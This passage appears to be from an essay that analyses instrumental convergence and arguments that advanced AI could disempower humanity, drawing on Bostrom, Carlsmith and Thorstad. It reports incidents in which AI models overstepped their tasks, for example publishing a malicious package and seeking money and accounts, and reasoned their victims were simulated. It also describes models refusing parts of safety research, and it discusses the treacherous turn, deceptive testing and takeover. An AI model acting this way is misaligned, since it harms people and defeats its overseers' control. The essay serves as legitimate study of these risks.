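GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack out of bounds. These reasons correspond to the low chance of success and the objection to the means in the earlier data centre example. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might therefore go ahead.

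### Acquiring things for the sake of the task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents, in which it found related behaviour in four different Claude models. Each model was given a security exercise and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. One of the models, Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious software package. To do that it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for money to pay for the number. Money was a subgoal several steps removed from the assigned task, much as we would expect from the thesis.

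Anthropic describes this as recklessness in narrow pursuit of a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between agents. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. The incidents are therefore evidence for Goal Pursuit about resources and access, at the scale of the task. They give little support to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and they don't show a model protecting itself or its values.

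Authorisation made a difference here too. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

### Simulations, tests and biased reasoning

Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it had sincerely and reasonably believed this, the incidents would tell us little about whether it would harm real people to complete a task. Järviniemi and colleagues think that it engaged in "motivated reasoning" instead. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that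 let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish tasks, but their evidence is indirect.

A system could give real weight to human welfare and still do harm in this way, by persuading itself that no humans are involved. Bostrom's thesis concerns what agents have reason to do given their goals and the facts, and doesn't cover bias in how they assess the facts. If success at tasks can bias a model's beliefs, good values offer less protection than the calculation about the cancer trial suggests.

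A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than usual because it thinks its victims are imaginary, or better because it thinks it is being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models raised it far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether those models' low rates reflect better values or better detection of tests.

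The results also vary greatly with the scenario. In Anthropic's replication of one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. In AISI's 100 scenarios, those two newer models attempted the attack in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

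Tests of more ordinary work have produced some reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. A model trying to preserve its goals might have reason to, because the research could help people detect or change those goals. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with some of the research.

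## What must be added to reach the conclusion that advanced AI would be catastrophic?

Some models in these tests and incidents tried to harm particular people, but none of them tried to take control of humanity. Writers who think a future system might do so rely on a longer argument, in which instrumental convergence is only one step.

Bostrom ends his 2012 paper by saying what we cannot safely assume about a superintelligence. He argues from orthogonality that we cannot "blithely assume" it will be benevolent or humble, and from convergence that we cannot assume one whose only goal is to calculate pi will leave people alone. In many situations it would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and people are certainly physical resources and possibly threats. The two theses support his cautious conclusion fairly well, because a real possibility of harm is enough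 to make it unwise to assume safety.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a stronger claim, that catastrophe is a plausible "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. It could have almost any final goal (orthogonality).
3. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have a reason to acquire resources without limit (convergence).
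4. People consist of useful resources, and they need many other resources to survive.
5. So the first superintelligence might have both the power and a reason to do things that would cause human extinction.

Neither thesis supports the claim about power, since a system might have good reason to take control of Earth's resources but lack the means. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists this claim as a separate premise, "Superpower", which is that the system would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control.

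The conclusion is also about what might happen, whereas a "default outcome" is something we should expect unless somebody prevents it. Orthogonality and convergence could both be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence, or if every superintelligence cares about people.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Suppose developers could give a superintelligent system any of 1,000 goals, 990 of which would be disastrous for people. If training were equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of a disastrous one would be 99%. If training produced one of the other ten goals 95% of the time, the chance would be 5%. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases, because it concerns only which goals a superintelligent system could have.

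Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with strong correlations between intelligence and particular goals in practice. It is easy to mistake the claim that a pairing of intelligence and goals is possible for a claim about how likely it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that a sentence by the researcher Stuart Armstrong reads more naturally as saying that all pairings of high intelligence and motivation are about equally likely, when he apparently meant that very few are impossible.

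Bostrom thinks it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That may be true if programmers have to write the goal by hand, but it is less clear for systems that learn from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a premise that fits today's systems better. They say AIs built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of ultimate goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. Someone could accept orthogonality and still reject this claim about training.

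### Seven missing premises

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini separate three questions: whether AI systems might seek power, whether they might obtain it, and whether this could lead to catastrophe. A fuller list has seven premises.

1. Developers build agents capable of overpowering humanity. The philosopher Leonard Dung defends this in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that such agents are practically possible by 2100, and that incentives and coordination problems mean somebody will build them. Thorstad cites Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith as sceptics about whether the technology is feasible.
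2. The agents' goals are seriously misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this from current methods. Thorstad thinks that nobody has shown the misalignment will be serious enough.
3. People cannot reliably detect the misalignment before deployment. Bostrom argues that a misaligned system would have a reason to behave well during testing, while Carlsmith expects ordinary tests to reveal many problems.
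4. The agents seek power on a large scale. Dung defends this premise, and Gallow and Thorstad dispute the usual arguments for it.
5. The agents' power comes at humanity's expense. Tarsney thinks this depends on the circumstances.
6. The agents succeed. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might well be able to, but Carlsmith considers success far from certain.
7. The result is catastrophic. Carlsmith is almost sure of this, but some philosophers deny it.

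Dung reasons that because disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, an AI with such goals will try to do it. This again infers pursuit from usefulness, with much higher stakes, and it needs the same kind of support as the inference to a takeover in the data centre example.

### Carlsmith's figures

Carlsmith's April 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Planning systems make and carry out plans using models of the world. They are strategically aware if those models are accurate enough to show what gaining power over people would achieve.

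He estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
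| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

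The 40% in the fifth row is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity if all the earlier premises were true, including that systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. The 5.4% beside it is his estimate of the chance that the earlier premises are true and the disempowerment also happens.

His lowest figures are for alignment difficulty and for the growth of the problem. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power on any possible input, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaves well on the inputs it actually receives. He also expected backlash, regulation and liability to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. On growth, he noted that a trillion dollars is the damage of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which falls far short of disempowering everyone.

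In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months makes his doubts about the first premise look dated. But even if the first two premises were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the product would be only 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Someone who arrives at a much higher figure must also disagree with him about alignment, scale or success.

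Carlsmith warned against trusting the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also discussed an objection that Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so an author can lower the result by adding premises. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again, though he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. The product is also a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

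The argument uses convergence in its third and fourth premises. According to Thorstad, its defenders expect misaligned systems to seek power because power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and they expect alignment to be hard because it is difficult to find useful goals that power wouldn't serve. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar states misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims. This is clearer because a system could have goals its designers dislike without seeking power.

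### How misaligned would the agents have to be?

Thorstad reconstructs the most common informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would likely seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Its premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would likely seek power to that degree.

Thorstad objects that no single sense of "misaligned" makes both premises plausible. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would not be surprising if developers deployed systems with flaws that small. But we have no reason to expect such a system to overthrow anyone. The premise about seeking power is plausible only if "misaligned" means something much worse. Thorstad suggests two possibilities. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent cares much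 less than it should about some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so strongly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

Researchers have seen training go wrong. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to value the keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs. A language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems train in a wider range of environments.

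A defender could answer that a small error can have large effects if the system is powerful enough. Suppose the green tea system values each extra cup at 1 unit and the permanent loss of human control at minus 1,000 trillion units. If it took control and made 8 billion people drink five extra cups a day, it would gain about 15 trillion units a year, and after about 70 years the tea would outweigh the loss. If it instead valued each additional cup less than the last, so that all the tea in the world could never be worth more than a trillion units, it would never have this reason to take control. The danger therefore depends on how far the system's values are from ours, whether those values have a ceiling, and how much the system could achieve. Thorstad's definition of rapid swamping allows for this. He can fairly reply that nobody has shown that training produces values without a ceiling.

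His appeal to moral understanding is weaker, since Claude Mythos 5 could write that its attack would harm a real person and continue anyway. But attacking one programmer's project is far from disempowering humanity, so this doesn't establish the degree of misalignment the argument requires either.

### Would a superintelligence keep a bad goal?

Thorstad's hope that capable systems will understand morality resembles an earlier objection about the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises:

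1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The claim about losing control is plausible if superintelligence means far more of the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence is instrumental, meaning skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, it does not follow that AI is an existential risk.

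Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't seem to help. If intelligence is general in both premises, orthogonality becomes doubtful, since people sometimes change their goals after thinking about them. If it is instrumental in both, we need an explanation of how the system becomes dangerous. Existing Go programs play better than any human but have no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, a program would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why it would, but Müller and Cannon think this makes the problem worse. A system that can think about its power supply as well as the board seems able to consider whether winning at Go is worth pursuing. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first thought but not the second.

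The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go system can have either thought, but it would judge any new goal by its current one, so it would usually keep the goal it has.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is true depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, because the number of wins is among the things held equal. If it means more suffering in the world, an intelligent system can recognize that the claim is true and still have no reason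 to care.

He concedes that this reply fails if three things are all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, and they would not be if the Tall Order were true. He doubts the Tall Order but does not rule it out, so he thinks the possibility that it is true lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the Tall Order had a 30% chance of being true and would eliminate a 10% risk, the risk would fall to 7%.

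Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be safe for us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. The system would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström answers the charge that the argument changes the meaning of a word. A Go system can discover that it needs electricity by reasoning about causes and effects, but such reasoning alone gives it no reason to stop caring about Go. His reply is less convincing for systems without one clear final goal. He suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are. If Amodei is right that language models pick up a mixture of humanlike motivations, they may be more like people than like the Go system in this respect, and reflection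 might change their goals, for better or worse.

### Could people find out before deployment?

Tarsney uses orthogonality and the difficulty of alignment to support the modest premise that if agents tend by default to pursue some goal, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying a new agent, that we have trained the tendency out of it. He is unsure how hard alignment will be, and cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents built on language models are easier to align reliably than those built by reinforcement learning.

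Bostrom is pessimistic about testing because of what he calls the treacherous turn, in which a misaligned system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a system is seriously misaligned, and well-aligned systems pass their tests 95% of the time. If misaligned systems pass only half the time, a pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 12%, but if misaligned systems also pass 95% of the time, the estimate stays at 20%.

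Carlsmith thinks deception of this kind is possible, but only if the system cares about what happens after deployment, gains enough from being deployed and avoids getting caught by people looking for deception. Tests could also catch systems that are misaligned but not yet skilled enough to hide it. The premise is therefore more plausible for a very capable system than for its early predecessors.

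### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

If power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, an agent can gain it without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested different toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them could get any pizza, so they all have absolute power over the order at the same time.

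Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and will not defer to one another. For example, if an AI system can ensure that it keeps running whatever its operators do, they cannot ensure that it stops. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering other agents is itself a convergent instrumental goal.

The pizza example offers limited reassurance, since each friend has power only because the others would give way. If an AI system could overrule people at any time, they would have power over a disputed outcome only as long as the system chose to defer to them.

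It is also unclear what losing power would amount to. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what it means for AI systems to gain power and for people to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. Thorstad reports that Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that disempowerment in many of these senses could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

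Whether advanced AI would disempower people depends on what "power" means. If AI systems cured most diseases and ran most of the economy, people would gain power in the sense that they could do more than they can today, but lose it in the sense that they would make a smaller share of the important decisions. According to Thorstad, the theorem of Turner and colleagues uses a notion of power that matches none of the three Bales describes. A proof that agents tend to seek power in the theorem's sense therefore does not show that they would disempower people in any of Bales's senses.

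### Success and catastrophe

Carlsmith does not think that systems seeking power on a very large scale are certain to succeed. A system that is good at hacking still has to beat the defences of its time, some of which will use AI. Building chip factories is slow, expensive and hard to hide, with costs in the billions of dollars. People may also get practice at correcting failures. After a serious incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or sign treaties, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power.

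Carlsmith also sees several ways correction could fail. Capabilities might improve too quickly for anybody to learn from smaller incidents. Careful developers might lose out to rivals whose systems are riskier but cheaper or more capable. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment and seize power only when other failures had weakened its opponents. People might instead end up sharing power with systems they could not remove. He considers that situation dire and possibly unstable, since those systems would still have reasons to gain more power.

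For the final premise, Tarsney describes three ways an AI system's rise to power might be catastrophic. Humanity's loss of power might be a catastrophe in itself. The system might use its power for a final goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might kill or enslave people on the way, so that they never threaten it.

Carlsmith is 95% confident that permanent and unintended disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Someone might disagree because they expect all very intelligent systems to arrive at the right objectives. Carlsmith answers that a program designed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. He does not claim that people have a deep right to rule over AI systems. Some of those systems might deserve moral concern,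 and sharing power with them might eventually be right, but he thinks people should choose to do so knowingly rather than be forced into it.

Thorstad mentions philosophers who reject the final premise on other grounds. Some hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better. Others think our successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

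People could also lose control in a way that the argument above doesn't describe. The online commentary *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* welcomes a paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that gradual improvements in AI could eventually disempower humanity "without any coordinated power-seeking". They expect this to happen mainly because machines become more competitive than people in almost every role in society. If they are right, advanced AI could be catastrophic even if the instrumental convergence thesis is false.

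### Which version does each step need?

The relevant goals are those of the systems that developers deploy, so someone who uses the argument does not have to show that almost every possible goal leads to power-seeking. How likely power-seeking has to be depends on the scenario. A single first superintelligence would have to be likely to seek power, but if developers deploy many different systems, a low rate of power-seeking might be enough, as long as one system or a small group could succeed in gaining power.

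Goal Realization, the claim about usefulness, is not enough to establish any of the seven steps. Several steps require a claim about what agents will pursue, and others do not depend on the thesis.

| Step | Version of the thesis needed | What else the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build capable agents | None | Technology and incentives |
| The agents' goals are seriously misaligned | None, unless the claim is that nearly every useful goal leads to power-seeking, which needs Goal Pursuit | How training shapes goals |
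| People cannot detect this before deployment | Goal Pursuit, applied to passing tests | The system's skill at deception and the quality of the tests |
| The agents seek power on a large scale | Goal Pursuit, in a form that covers very large amounts of power | The chance of success, the alternatives and the agents' objections to the means |
| Their power comes at humanity's expense | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which combines this step with the one before | Whether aims conflict and who gives way |
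| The agents succeed | None for their ability; Goal Pursuit, applied to survival, if they have to resist shutdown | Rivals, defences and people's ability to correct failures |
| The result is catastrophic | None | What people lose, what the agents do with their power and which outcomes count as catastrophic |
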